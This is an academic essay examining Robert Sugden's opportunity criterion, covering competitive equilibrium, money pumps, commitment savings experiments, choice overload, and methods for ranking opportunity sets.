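The pensioner can take her cruise only if somebody is willing to sell her one. In a market, a person's opportunity set contains everything she could reach by trading at current prices, and those prices depend on what other people are willing to buy and sell. When a second baker opens on a street, customers can get more for their money, but the first baker may get less for her bread, and nobody asked for her consent. Sugden concludes that everyone can have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's range is allowed to grow or shrink with other people's choices. An economist therefore can't defend the market by promising that every change will enlarge every citizen's opportunity set.

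Adding up each person's opportunity set would also count things that people can't all have at once. At today's price, any one customer could buy the shop's last ten pears, but ten customers couldn't each buy all ten. Shops keep stocks, so one customer can usually change her mind without causing a shortage. But Sugden wants a test that would also apply to economies without shops.

He therefore considers interactive opportunity, which is what the members of a group could achieve by trading among themselves. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, defines it using three terms.

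- A trade within a group is *feasible* if the members can carry it out with what they own between them, so that whatever one member gains, another gives up.
- It is *allowable* if each member's part in it belongs to that member's opportunity set.
- A member's part is *dominated* if the same opportunity set offers more money and the same amount of everything else.

Money here means a good that everyone always wants more of. Without it, Sugden could not call one option plainly worse than another, because he no longer uses people's preferences.

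Sugden uses these terms to define the Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion (SIOC), which the 2016 paper called the Strong Opportunity Criterion. An economy satisfies SIOC if the market clears and every feasible trade within every group is either allowable or dominated for at least one member. The market clears when, for each good, the amount that some people actually choose to give up equals the amount that others actually choose to take.

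In symbols, let *I* be the set of all the people in the economy and *Oᵢ* the opportunity set of person *i*. Let *qᵢ*(*g*) be the amount of good *g* that *i* gains in a trade, which is negative if *i* gives some up, and let *qᵢ* be the full list of these amounts. A trade within a group *S* is feasible if the sum of *qᵢ*(*g*) over the members of *S* is zero for every good *g*, and no member gives up more than they have. SIOC requires the market to clear and, for every non-empty *S* ⊆ *I* and every feasible trade within *S*, that either

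- *qᵢ* ∈ *Oᵢ* for every *i* in *S*, or
- *qᵢ* is dominated in *Oᵢ* for some *i* in *S*.

A group can be a single person, whose only feasible "trade" is to keep what she has. So under SIOC nobody has to trade what they started with for something they like less.

### Apples and pears

Suppose Ann has ten apples, Ben has ten pears, and apples serve as money. Each can swap any number of one fruit for the same number of the other. Ann's opportunity set contains every pair (−*x*, *x*) and Ben's contains every pair (*x*, −*x*), where *x* is between 0 and 10 and each pair lists the change in apples, then the change in pears.

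Any trade between them gives Ann some pears and Ben some apples. If the numbers are equal, the trade is open to both. If they differ, the trade is dominated for whoever gives more fruit than they get. If Ann would have to give six apples for four pears, for example, she could get the four pears for four apples instead. If Ben would have to give six pears for four apples, he could get six apples for his six pears. These cases cover every possible trade, so the economy satisfies SIOC as long as Ann and Ben choose to swap the same number.

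Now suppose the law makes them trade through a depot that keeps half of everything it handles, so each must give two pieces of fruit to get one. On these terms they both keep their own fruit, so the market clears, but the economy no longer satisfies SIOC.

| Trade between Ann and Ben | Swapping one for one | Giving two to get one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apples for 4 pears | Open to both | Closed to both, dominated for neither |
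| 6 apples for 4 pears | Dominated for Ann | Closed to both, dominated for neither |
| 4 apples for 6 pears | Dominated for Ben | Closed to both, dominated for neither |

The depot would charge Ann eight apples for four pears and give Ben two apples for his four pears. Swapping four apples for four pears directly would be better for both of them than the depot's terms. They have enough fruit to do this, and only the rule stops them.

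This argument holds whether or not Ann likes pears. She may prefer apples on Mondays and pears on Tuesdays, or whichever fruit the depot displays at the front. The economy fails because she and Ben *might* want the swap, where "might" covers any preferences people could plausibly have. Their actual choices matter only for whether the market clears. If Ann wanted five pears at a one-for-one exchange rate and Ben would part with only three, the price would have to change.

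### What a competitive market guarantees

Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium satisfies SIOC. In a competitive equilibrium, each good has a single price at which everyone is free to buy or sell, and the market clears. The proof doesn't assume that people's choices are consistent. Their choices may depend on what else is on offer, or on what they already own, as they did for the students with the mugs.

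It does assume a very simple economy. People trade fixed amounts of goods in a single period, can divide the goods as finely as they like, and always want more money. There is no production or pollution, and trading costs nothing. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Take any feasible trade within any group, and value each member's gains and losses at market prices. If *p*(*g*) is the price of good *g*, member *i*'s total is the sum of *p*(*g*) × *qᵢ*(*g*) over all goods.
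2. The members' totals add up to zero, because whatever one gains, another gives up.
3. If every member's total is zero, each could have made the same exchange at market prices. The trade is therefore either allowable or dominated.
4. If the totals are not all zero, at least one is negative. That member could have had the same goods at market prices and kept some money, so the trade is dominated.

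For example, when Ann gives Ben six apples for four pears, her total at the market price of one apple per pear is −6 + 4 = −2, and Ben's is +2. She could have bought the pears at the market price and saved two apples.

Sugden's theorem is similar to the older first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which implies that in a competitive equilibrium nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The usual proof of the older theorem requires each person to have a consistent ranking of outcomes, which Sugden's proof doesn't need. If people do have consistent preferences and always want more money, an economy that satisfies SIOC is also efficient in the older theorem's sense.

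Sugden's summary is that a competitive market lets each person get whatever they want and are willing to pay for. Being willing to pay for something means being willing to give up enough to get other people to supply it.

The theorem would be of little use if prices that clear the market didn't exist. In the standard theory, economists derive the existence of these prices from assumptions about rational preferences. Sugden instead makes two assumptions about behaviour. The first is that total demand for each good changes without sudden jumps as prices change. The second is that if a good becomes expensive enough, people will try to sell so much of it that they want more money in total than there is. He defends both as plausible generalizations about large numbers of people. There is some doubt about the first, since demand could jump if many shoppers react to the same round-number price,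 but small jumps would probably matter little in practice.

In a small economy, arrangements other than a competitive market can also satisfy SIOC. Suppose Ann and Ben each have some apples and pears. Ben can sell pears for two apples each or buy them for one apple each, while Ann can buy pears for two apples each but sell them for only one. Ann buys a few pears from Ben, and the market clears. This looks unfair to Ann, but it satisfies SIOC because if she offered less than two apples for a pear, the trade would be dominated for Ben, who can already get two.

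But if there are two Anns and two Bens, the Anns can trade with each other. One could sell the other a pear for one and a half apples. Otherwise the buyer would pay two apples and the seller would get one, so the trade isn't dominated for either of them. The larger economy fails the test because the rules don't allow this trade.

Sugden proves that this happens in general. If an arrangement still satisfies SIOC however many copies of the economy are combined, it must be as close as one likes to a market with a single price for each good. The proof concerns the exchanges that the rules close to someone even though they aren't dominated for that person. If some mixture of these exchanges added up to no net gain or loss, a large enough economy would contain the right numbers of each kind of person to carry it out, and would fail SIOC. So no such mixture can exist. With two goods, one can therefore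 draw a straight line through the point of no trade that misses all these exchanges, except some that lie as close as one likes to the open or dominated ones, and the slope of that line gives the price.

This converse shows how demanding SIOC is. The two Anns have the same tastes and the same fruit, so they would probably never want to trade with each other, but the test still requires that they could. An economy also fails if a shop takes even a small margin and customers can't deal with each other directly, just as it would if trade were banned. Bernheim objected that an economy can only pass or fail. Sugden accepted this and has sketched a way of comparing economies.

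### A consumer who goes round in circles

The theorem shows what follows once every good has a single price, but not how such prices come about. In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) had already modelled traders who might bring them about. Rational traders come to an economy from outside and compete for profit by dealing with consumers whose preferences needn't be coherent. They look for arbitrage, buying goods where they are cheap and selling them where they are expensive. In equilibrium, no trader can make more profit by changing its offers while the others keep theirs, and the economy satisfies an earlier version of Sugden's test.

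Competition matters most for consumers whose preferences are circular. Suppose Cleo has an apple. She prefers a plum to an apple, a pear to a plum, and an apple to a pear, and would pay up to ten cents for each swap. A trader with no rivals can charge her ten cents each time to swap the apple for a plum, the plum for a pear, and the pear for her original apple. She has her apple back but has lost thirty cents, and the trader can repeat this cycle, known as a money pump.

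A rival can take the trader's business by charging nine cents a swap, and another can take it by charging eight. If trading costs nothing, they will keep undercutting each other until each fruit has one price. Suppose an apple costs $1.00, a plum $1.06 and a pear $1.10. Cleo pays six cents to move from apple to plum and four to move from plum to pear, then gets ten cents back when she returns to the apple, so she still has all her money. This would be true at any fixed prices, because the price differences around a circle always add up to zero.

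Sugden concludes that in a competitive environment the overall effects of money pumps are benign. Traders who try to exploit Cleo compete away the profit from doing so. Some inconsistent people, like the woman who never trades, were never at risk. Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) showed that people can break all the standard consistency requirements and still be immune to money pumps.

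The argument also works for people who change their minds over time. Suppose a man will pay $7 for an umbrella on a wet Monday and sell it for $3 on a sunny Tuesday. A lone dealer could make $4 from him each time the weather went from wet to sunny. If competing dealers bought and sold umbrellas at $5, he could have one whenever he wanted it and get his money back afterwards. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) extends the earlier result to economies in which people can store goods and trade them in more than one period.

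This is a good answer to the claim that inconsistent people need protection from every clever trader. It is less reassuring in markets with few sellers, and Sugden accepts the usual case for acting against cartels and monopolies. Prices can also move between Monday and Tuesday, and real dealers have costs to cover. More importantly, competition only protects Cleo from paying too much for what she wants. If she wants something that is bad for her, such as cigarettes, and is willing to pay for it, the market will supply it at cost.

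### Does exchange count apart from welfare?

This last point is Sunstein's main objection. In *Voluntary agreements*, Sunstein (2021) applies his usual test of welfare to agreements, so he would protect most of them but allow nudges, mandates or even bans where people lack information or are biased. He adds that in actual agreements some people have more information and power than others. He rejects Buchanan's idea that the market consists only of exchanges, writing that "Embodying voluntary exchange processes cannot be self-justifying." He thinks the kind of life people are able to have matters most.

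Geoffrey Brennan and Hartmut Kliemt, who have much more sympathy with Sugden's liberalism, argue in *Sugden's community of advantage* that he faces a related dilemma. If he holds that society should honour voluntary choices, he seems to be taking a view from nowhere himself. Otherwise he must rely on people already respecting one another in ways that aren't open to negotiation.

Sugden replies that he isn't claiming that voluntary exchange has ultimate moral value. He is like a financial adviser who tells a client that a larger pension is in her interest without discussing what makes a life good. A citizen may care about her health, her children or her sense of being in control, and may choose between jobs or shops with those in mind. Opportunity comes before welfare only because it gives her the options through which she pursues whatever matters to her.

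This answers the charge that he is moralizing, but it leaves much for the citizen to decide. If she values opportunities because of what she can do with them, she may want help where she expects to use them badly. Sugden can agree, as he does with insurance clauses, if she accepts that she makes the mistake. But he disagrees with Sunstein about people who don't accept it, such as the car buyer who has read the fuel costs and still chooses the less efficient car. Sugden says that a contractarian argument for fuel-economy rules can't begin unless buyers believe they are overlooking the fuel costs.

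Sugden (2023) has since turned this into a proposal for cost-benefit analysis, in which officials would count only the effects of a project that people don't pass on to one another through voluntary transactions. A car's pollution would count, since the other people who breathe it never agreed to it, but the buyer's fuel bill presumably wouldn't, because she took it on when she chose the car.

Sunstein would rather base a contract theory on the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", an imaginary agreement among people who don't know what place they will have in society, because it removes irrelevant influences on their judgement. Sugden objects that Rawls's imaginary parties have much the same relation to real people as the inner rational agent does. Sugden has a point, but Sunstein's worry about unequal power remains. A worker with no savings and only one possible employer may agree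 to terms she would never accept if she had another offer. Sugden can recommend breaking up the employer's monopoly, but he has no separate measure of how badly she is doing.

Brennan and Kliemt's dilemma is harder to resolve. Ann and Ben can't trade voluntarily unless each already refrains from taking the other's fruit. Sugden tries to justify this restraint as something citizens could agree on for their own benefit. In his book, he recommends a "Principle of Mutual Benefit", under which people who have chosen to deal with one another should meet each other's normal expectations, as long as the others do the same. He argues that everyone gains if honest trading becomes the normal practice. That gives people a reason to want the norm, though perhaps not to follow it when they could gain by cheating. Sugden answers that people can come to see themselves as pursuing a joint benefit, not only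 their own.

There is also a political difficulty. Buchanan wanted constitutional rules that everyone could accept, but most voters don't share his enthusiasm for markets. Sugden replies that he is offering advice, which a democracy may reject, and that he addresses people "in their market personas". For example, the residents of a small town might vote to protect its traditional shops and then drive to a new hypermarket. He doesn't claim that either preference has more authority. But the problem of context returns, because the same person judges differently when voting and when shopping, and Sugden addresses his advice to the shopper.

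### What people start with

SIOC takes people's initial holdings as given. If Ann started with a thousand apples and a thousand pears, and Ben with a single pear, their economy would satisfy it as long as they could trade at one price and the market cleared. If the government first gave Ben half of Ann's fruit, the new economy could also satisfy it. Sugden says that his criterion, like the older standard of efficiency, doesn't assess distribution. So his theorem can't support an argument for or against redistribution.

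SIOC is most awkward when someone has nothing. Suppose Carl has no fruit. His only option is to go without, yet the economy still satisfies SIOC. Any feasible trade that gave him fruit would require Ann or Ben to give it up for nothing. Keeping an apple dominates giving it away, and selling a pear dominates giving it away, so SIOC doesn't require that gifts be possible. An economist who measured welfare could say that an apple would do more good for Carl than for Ann, but Sugden can't, because he has given up that comparison.

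Sugden deals with distribution separately, when he asks whether people would go on supporting a market. He doesn't think markets reward people according to effort or talent. He quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's remark that in a market we all receive "benefits which we have not deserved in any moral sense", and people suffer undeserved losses as well. A baker who loses customers to a better baker may have worked just as hard as before. Sugden thinks people's support can be sustained by the expectation of continuing to benefit, starting from a baseline that changes over time and that no abstract principle of fairness can justify.

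Every citizen has to be able to share that expectation, since Sugden recommends the market to each of them separately. He concludes that this usually requires some form of social insurance, although a market couldn't work if it insured people fully against undeserved losses. This is a reason to help Carl, but it doesn't determine how much help he should get. Most people without property can at least sell their labour, but someone too ill to work is in Carl's position and has little reason to agree to the market unless the agreement includes insurance.

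## Are more options always in a person's interest?

Sugden recommends markets to citizens because markets give them opportunities, so his advice is only as sound as the Individual Opportunity Criterion. In his 2018 book he states the criterion without exceptions: "any expansion of a person's opportunity set promotes her interests". Taken literally, this is false if even one person has a good reason to want fewer options. But an adviser on economic policy can use a rule that holds for most people most of the time, and Sugden often defends the criterion as a rule of that kind. An objection can therefore refute the literal claim and still leave him a usable rule.

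### The Mars bar at four o'clock

Sugden would offer the worker a snack trolley with both apples and Mars bars. Suppose she knows at lunch that she will take a Mars bar at four o'clock, regrets it in advance, and would like the trolley to carry only apples. She is right about both nutrition and her own future behaviour.

She might want the Mars bars gone even if she could resist them, because resisting takes effort. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer have a model of this. Let *u*(*x*) be how good she thinks snack *x* is when she plans her day, and *v*(*x*) how strongly it tempts her when it is in front of her. A menu is then worth

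max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* can each be any snack on the menu. She takes the snack with the highest *u* + *v*. Her effort is the gap between the strongest temptation on the menu and the pull of the snack she takes. Say that *u* is 10 for the apple and 6 for the Mars bar, while *v* is 0 for the apple and 3 for the Mars bar. A trolley with only apples is worth 10 to her. If it also carries Mars bars she still takes the apple, because 10 + 0 is more than 6 + 3, but the menu is now worth only 10 − 3 = 7. The Mars bar has made her worse off although she never touched it.

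Sugden could accept the arithmetic and still ask why the worker's feelings at lunch should decide the matter. At four o'clock she may think she was being too strict with herself earlier. His "continuing" person, whom the book calls a responsible agent, identifies at each moment with her past, present and future actions.

Schubert (2015) objected that people aren't like this. He argued that Sugden's standard presupposes that people who are unsure what they will want later reject any kind of self-constraint, and that the responsible person "can hardly serve as a convincing role model" for a contractarian. The objection is especially awkward for Sugden because he has to convince the citizens themselves, whereas an economist who advises a social planner can describe citizens however suits the theory. Someone who has asked a friend to hide the biscuits won't recognize herself in the responsible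 person, so Sugden will have trouble convincing her.

In his reply, Sugden wrote that a present opportunity to restrict future opportunities has "zero value" on his approach, and that people who want to restrict themselves are "exceptional". Fumagalli (2022) quotes and disputes both remarks in *Preferences versus opportunities*. He thinks self-constraint is common and sees no reason why economists should favour the self that acts over the self that plans.

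An economist who favours the planning self needs a reason too, since people also make plans in a passing mood. Sometimes the worker supplies that reason herself. If at four o'clock, while unwrapping her snack, she still says she wishes the trolley had carried only apples, she has the same wish in both moods. Sugden accepts nudges for people in this position, such as Tom the dieter, so it is odd that a criterion meant to represent people's interests leaves out her wish. Her case is a counterexample to the literal claim that more options are always in a person's interest. How much it limits the claim's use as a working rule depends on how many people are like her.

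### What a lock adds and what it takes away

There are several ways to keep her from the Mars bar, and they affect her options differently. One would be a vending machine that she could set at lunch to sell her only apples for the rest of the day.

| Arrangement | Her decision at lunch | Her options at four o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| No lock exists | None | Apple or Mars bar |
| She can set a lock, and doesn't | Lock or no lock | Apple or Mars bar |
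| She can set a lock, and does | Lock or no lock | Apple |
| Her employer stocks only apples | None | Apple |

The lock gives her an extra choice at lunch but no new snack, since she could always have eaten the apple. If opportunity means what she can end up eating, the lock adds nothing, which fits Sugden's "zero value". If it means the plans she can carry out, the lock adds the plan of having an apple for certain. Once she sets it, she has fewer options than before. Sugden's criterion counts chances to change one's mind, so it would favour a lock that opens whenever she asks, though she would answer that such a lock is useless to her.

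If her employer stocks only apples, the result for her is the same as if she had locked the machine, but her colleagues are restricted too, including some who like Mars bars and never asked for help. Her wish to constrain herself is therefore a reason to offer people locks, but not to remove options for everyone.

Many commitments do add options in Sugden's sense, because they bind a person to somebody else. If a borrower couldn't commit herself to repaying, nobody would lend her the money for a house. By committing, she gives up the later option of keeping the money but gets a home she could not otherwise have had. Such commitments are consistent with Sugden's criterion, and markets would hardly work without them.

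Fumagalli mentions a related objection, that people can all lose when each of them gains an option. Suppose Ann and Ben fish in the same lake, under a rule that limits each to a small catch worth 3. Without the rule, each may take a large catch instead. If only one of them does, that person gets 4 and the other gets nothing, and if both do, they get 1 each. Each does better with a large catch whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1 instead of 3.

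Ann has one more thing she can do, but her opportunity set hasn't grown, because the criterion counts what she can obtain rather than the actions open to her. Under the rule she could obtain 3, but once Ben overfishes she can obtain only 0 or 1. Sugden agrees that his argument for larger opportunity sets may not apply when people's choices interact like this, which is partly why he developed a separate account of interactive opportunity.

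### How many people want to be bound?

Economists can test whether people who want to restrict themselves are "exceptional". In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin did so with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines. They designed a savings account that locked a client's money until a date, or until the balance reached an amount, that the client chose at the start. It paid 4 percent interest, the same as the bank's ordinary account. Clients could withdraw early only for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. For somebody who expects no trouble leaving savings alone, this account is worse than the ordinary one.

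The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them, or 28.4 percent, opened one. Most of those 202 also paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank had the key to, though anyone could have broken it open.

The researchers had earlier asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Some were impatient about the near choice but patient about the distant one, which suggests they make patient plans and then abandon them. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, although the estimate is imprecise. The difference among men was small and could easily be due to chance.

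A year later, clients offered the account had added an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more to their total savings at the bank than a control group that received neither a visit nor an offer, a rise of roughly 80 percent on their starting savings. A third group had received the same home visit and encouragement to save, but was not offered the account. Compared with that group, the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. However, Ashraf and colleagues found that clients offered the account were about 6 percentage points more likely than the third group to increase their savings by over a fifth, so the lock probably had some effect beyond that of the encouragement.

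By then 110 of the accounts with a chosen date had matured, and the owners of 109 left their money locked up for another term. This is weaker evidence than it looks that people who bind themselves don't resent it later, because half of all the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, or $2, and their owners may not have thought that worth a trip to the bank. More than a quarter of clients wanted a lock if the test is opening an account, but about one in seven did if the test is putting in any more money.

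J-PAL's *Commitments to Save* (2021), a review by a research network that specializes in randomized trials, covers 21 savings products in 12 trials across Africa and Asia. More than 20 percent of the people offered each product took it up, and 87 percent did so for one Kenyan account. Some people had reasons other than wanting to restrict themselves. The Kenyan account charged high fees for withdrawals, but its customers had no bank account before and may have wanted somewhere safe to keep their money. Other products were regular visits from a deposit collector, which people might find convenient.

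Another Kenyan trial in the review comes closer to isolating the effect of the lock. Members of savings groups received metal boxes to save for health expenses. Of those who held their own key, 74 percent used the box, compared with 65 percent of those whose key was held by a charity worker. So most people were willing to use the box without holding the key, but they found it slightly less attractive, perhaps because they worried about needing the money in an emergency.

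Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes a later Philippine trial in which 42 percent of people opened an account with restricted withdrawals and 27 percent opened one that committed them to regular instalments. J-PAL reports that only 21 percent of those who opened the restricted account went on to deposit money in it. That is about 9 percent of everyone offered it.

These trials studied saving by people on low incomes, and demand for locks on cake or cigarettes may be quite different. Some savers may also have wanted protection from relatives rather than from themselves. A woman whose brother-in-law asks for a loan every payday can truthfully tell him that the bank won't release the money. Her lock widens her opportunities by Sugden's own standard, since without it she might never get to spend her savings. Even so, the trials are much better evidence than the gambling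 lockouts that Sugden cited against Sunstein. They suggest that people who want to restrict themselves are a minority, but too large a one to call exceptional.

In 2021 Sugden conceded much of this. He wrote that his book had "relatively little to say" about self-control problems that people acknowledge, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are. He also accepted that someone who expects to be tempted by, for example, a new hypermarket might want to restrict their future opportunities.

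Sugden could make this concession and keep his working rule. He could add to it that people benefit from being able to bind themselves, and recommend that banks and courts uphold such arrangements when people ask for them. But his idea of the continuing person would lose some of its simplicity. If a client locked up her money last summer until Christmas and demands it back in March, the bank has to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her current one. The Green Bank followed the earlier instruction unless the client had a hospital bill.

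It is also hard to let one person restrict her own options in a place she shares with others. A supermarket can't remove the sweets from the checkout for one customer and leave them for the next, though a customer who wants to avoid them can go to a different shop. Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *The limits of opportunity-only*, imagine a shopper who avoids the store with more options so that she won't end up eating pizza, and infer that an increase in opportunities is not unambiguously good. But she can avoid the larger store only because there is a smaller one. Although she prefers to shop where there are fewer options, she benefits from having a choice of stores, which is the sort of opportunity Sugden thinks markets supply.

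### Can a menu be too long?

People can also want fewer options even when they don't expect to be tempted. Choosing takes effort, and a long menu can require so much that people choose nothing, which psychologists call choice overload. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, a grocery store set out either 6 or 24 exotic jams for shoppers to taste. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 percent of them used their coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30 percent of those who stopped at the smaller one.

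The result turned out not to be typical. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the average effect of offering more options was virtually zero. But the results varied a good deal. In some experiments a larger assortment put people off or left them less satisfied, and in others it made them readier to choose and happier with what they got. Long menus may therefore harm some people and help others, even if the average effect is zero. Overload seems more likely when the options are hard to compare or when people don't know what they want.

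More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Dar and Gul (2024) still sort the literature into evidence for and against. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* studies real purchases on a food delivery platform, where a larger range brought in new customers but made purchases less frequent. Perhaps people like the idea of a wide range more than they like choosing from one, though they might order less often for other reasons.

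If some menus are too long, whether this counts against Sugden depends on what happens to the original options. If a shop puts 18 new jams on a separate shelf, a customer can ignore them and buy her usual one as easily as before. If it scatters them among the old ones, finding her usual jam might take two minutes instead of ten seconds. The shop still stocks all the old jams, but she has lost the option of getting hers in ten seconds, so her new opportunity set doesn't contain the old one and the criterion doesn't imply that she is better off.

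This saves the criterion from refutation but makes it harder to apply. To judge a customer's opportunities, an economist has to find out what the customer can notice, understand and reach, not just what is in stock. Sugden already accepts something similar about the small print in insurance contracts.

This way out also fails for some kinds of overload. A diner who picks one dish from a list of sixty may enjoy it less because she keeps thinking about the other fifty-nine, even if she found it at once. She has every option that a short menu would have given her, but she would still have preferred the short menu. Her case is another counterexample to the literal claim, but the meta-analysis gives no reason to think that most customers are like her.

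Sugden expects markets to deal with much of the problem of choice overload, because retailers who make shopping easier will attract more customers. Dold and Rizzo, who disagree with him about much else, accept this. They think overload may not be severe in many real situations, and they agree that some complaints about it may come from snobbery about what other people like to buy. But a shop gains from making shopping easier only up to the point where people buy, and a seller of complicated tariffs may prefer its customers to stay confused.

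### A longer menu and a sense of control

Dold and Rizzo's own objection is that people value agency as well as opportunity, and that a larger opportunity set can reduce their agency. By agency they mean a person's sense of being competent and in control of their choices. In one of their examples, a person faces four menus, each containing the next, and may rank the smallest above the largest because she feels less in control with the longer menus.

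This could happen through what psychologists call the decoy effect. Suppose a phone company sells 10 gigabytes of data for $20 and 20 gigabytes for $30, and then adds a plan with 9 gigabytes for $22. Nobody should want the new plan, since the $20 one gives more data for less money. But it can make the $20 plan look like a bargain, and some customers who would have bought 20 gigabytes switch to 10. The extra option is of no use to these customers, yet it has steered their choice. If they found out, they might well feel less in control than before.

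Sugden agrees that a sense of competence and autonomy contributes to most people's well-being, and that people develop it best in surroundings that give them feedback, challenges they can meet and chances to acquire new tastes. But he compares agency to health, since people can pursue either through the options they have, for example by taking the more interesting of two jobs or joining a choral society. He therefore doesn't count opportunity as a further ingredient of welfare to weigh against them. He thinks private matters, such as keeping a resolution to go running every morning, fall outside a theory of what people can agree on.

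This works well for jobs and choirs, because a person can look at each one and judge how it would affect her sense of control. It works less well when the menu itself affects her. A customer can't choose to see the phone company's plans without the decoy, and by the time she picks a plan, the decoy has already influenced her. Sugden could say that she should look for a company with a simpler list, but to do this she would have to know how the longer list affects her.

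*Taking psychology seriously*, a later critique, makes a similar point about skills. It regards Sugden's criterion as a step in the right direction, but argues that people also need "agentic capabilities" to feel in control of what they do. Dold and Rizzo mention "boosts", measures that improve people's ability to make decisions, either by teaching them directly, as in a course on compound interest, or by presenting information more clearly. A boost removes no options, so Sugden has no reason to oppose it if people want it, and in practice he and his critics may recommend many of the same measures.

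Dold and Rizzo disagree with Sugden more over what people are like. They draw on Buchanan, who held that people want liberty so that they can become who they wish to be. Sugden admires Buchanan but doesn't share this view. He told an interviewer in 2020 that he had never felt a desire to change himself, and added, "My hunch is that most people don't feel like that." His own experience is thin evidence for a claim about most people, and many people buy gym memberships in January, which suggests that they do want to change. Still, someone who wants to remake herself needs opportunities to do it. Dold and Rizzo have shown that the number of options is a poor guide to how well a person can use them. This is a reason to consider more than opportunity, and it limits what economists can conclude from the opportunity criterion, but it gives no general reason to think that people gain from having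 fewer options.

### Do preferences do any better?

Fumagalli accepts that measuring welfare by preferences is hard, but argues that opportunity is no more reliable a foundation. His main question is why an added option is supposed to be good for someone who doesn't want it.

Suppose the snack trolley adds liquorice, which the worker never chooses. If the liquorice benefits her because opportunities are valuable in themselves, Sugden needs to give people an argument for this, since many of them don't value opportunities that way and he wants to stay neutral between different ideas of a good life. If it benefits her because of what she can do with it, the benefit varies from case to case, and some options, such as the chance to start an addictive drug, will predictably do harm. If it benefits her because she *might* come to want it, somebody has to decide which wants are worth providing for.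 In 1998 Sugden conceded that there seemed to be no way to do this without "contestable ideas" of what is normal, reasonable or natural to prefer. Fumagalli concludes that Sugden's approach relies on the same kind of judgement as the attempts to reconstruct latent preferences, which Sugden rejects.

Sugden doesn't claim that opportunities are valuable in themselves, so he has to rely on what people might want. Fumagalli is right that this requires a judgement, but it is a much easier one than purification requires. To recommend a trolley with cake and fruit, Sugden only has to decide that Joe might plausibly want either. He can be quite sure of that without any idea how an error-free Joe would weigh the pleasure of cake against its effect on his waistline.

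Fumagalli's objection to the contractarian part of the theory is stronger. An economist who measures welfare by preferences can recommend a policy that suits most people, provided it doesn't seriously harm the rest. Sugden has to persuade each person separately, so the minority who want fewer options are a bigger problem for him. If 28 percent of a bank's clients want a lock, he can't answer them by saying that the other 72 percent are happy without one.

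When people can restrict their own options individually, Sugden can satisfy both those who want restrictions and those who don't, because offering restrictions to some takes nothing from the others. But in a shared canteen or at a shared checkout, one person may want the cake removed and another may want it kept. A contractarian then has no grounds for recommending either arrangement unless the two can reach a bargain. Economists who rely on informed preferences could at least try to estimate which arrangement would do more good, though they would first have to decide whose preferences about the cake were informed.

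Neither approach is better in every case. A customer whose taste for cake depends on how it is displayed may have no informed preference for an economist to find. But if a saver consistently wants a lock on her savings, her informed preference is easy to identify, and the bare opportunity criterion has trouble with her case. Fumagalli's comparison therefore undermines the idea that economists can avoid judging what people have reason to want by talking about opportunities instead, though it doesn't refute Sugden.

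He also objects that the criterion ranks one opportunity set above another only when the first contains every option in the second, which is not true of most of the sets that policymakers have to compare. This objection would apply even if everybody wanted as many options as possible.

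## How can two sets of options be compared when neither contains the other?

Suppose the firm's snack trolley offers workers red apples and Mars bars, and the firm plans to replace the Mars bars with green apples and bananas. Sugden's Individual Opportunity Criterion can't rank the old "mixed" trolley against the new "fruit" trolley, because each offers something the other doesn't.

Most reforms add some options and remove others. If a city closes a street to traffic, people can sit outside a café there but can no longer drive through. When the price of pears rises relative to the price of apples, people who sell pears can afford more and people who buy them can afford less. With ten snacks to choose from, a firm could stock a trolley in 1,023 different ways, and in only about 11 percent of the possible pairs would one trolley include everything on the other. Economists have proposed several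 ways of ranking the options in the remaining pairs, but each requires a value judgement that the containment criterion avoids.

### Counting the options

The simplest way is to count the options in each set. The mixed trolley has two options and the fruit trolley has three, so the fruit trolley ranks higher. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, call this principle "naive" but prove that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to follow it. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, set out the axioms as follows.

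- Any two menus with a single option each give the same freedom of choice, since neither gives any.
- A menu of two options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

The ranking must also be transitive, so that a menu that beats a second menu also beats anything the second one ties with.

The trolley example shows why these axioms lead to counting. A trolley with only Mars bars ties with a trolley with only bananas, because each has a single option. Adding red apples to both preserves the tie, so the mixed trolley ties with a trolley of red apples and bananas. Red and green apples together rank above red apples alone. Adding bananas to both preserves that ranking, so the fruit trolley ranks above the trolley of red apples and bananas, and therefore above the mixed trolley. The same steps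 work for menus of any length. Swapping one option for another never changes a menu's rank and adding one always raises it, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

The fruit trolley wins only because it has two kinds of apple, and the firm could raise its score further by stocking a third. The problem comes from the axiom about adding the same option to both menus. Red apples alone tie with bananas alone, so the two menus must still tie when green apples are added to both. Yet someone who can have a banana or a green apple seems to have more choice than someone who can have a red apple or a green one. Pattanaik and Xu raised this problem themselves, with the example of a blue car, a red car and a train.

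They later proposed sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups, a method that Ryan (2012) summarizes in *Freedom of Opportunity*. If the two kinds of apple form one group, each trolley has two groups. If all fruit forms one group, the mixed trolley has two groups and the other has one. Which trolley offers more freedom therefore depends on how similar someone judges an apple to be to a banana.

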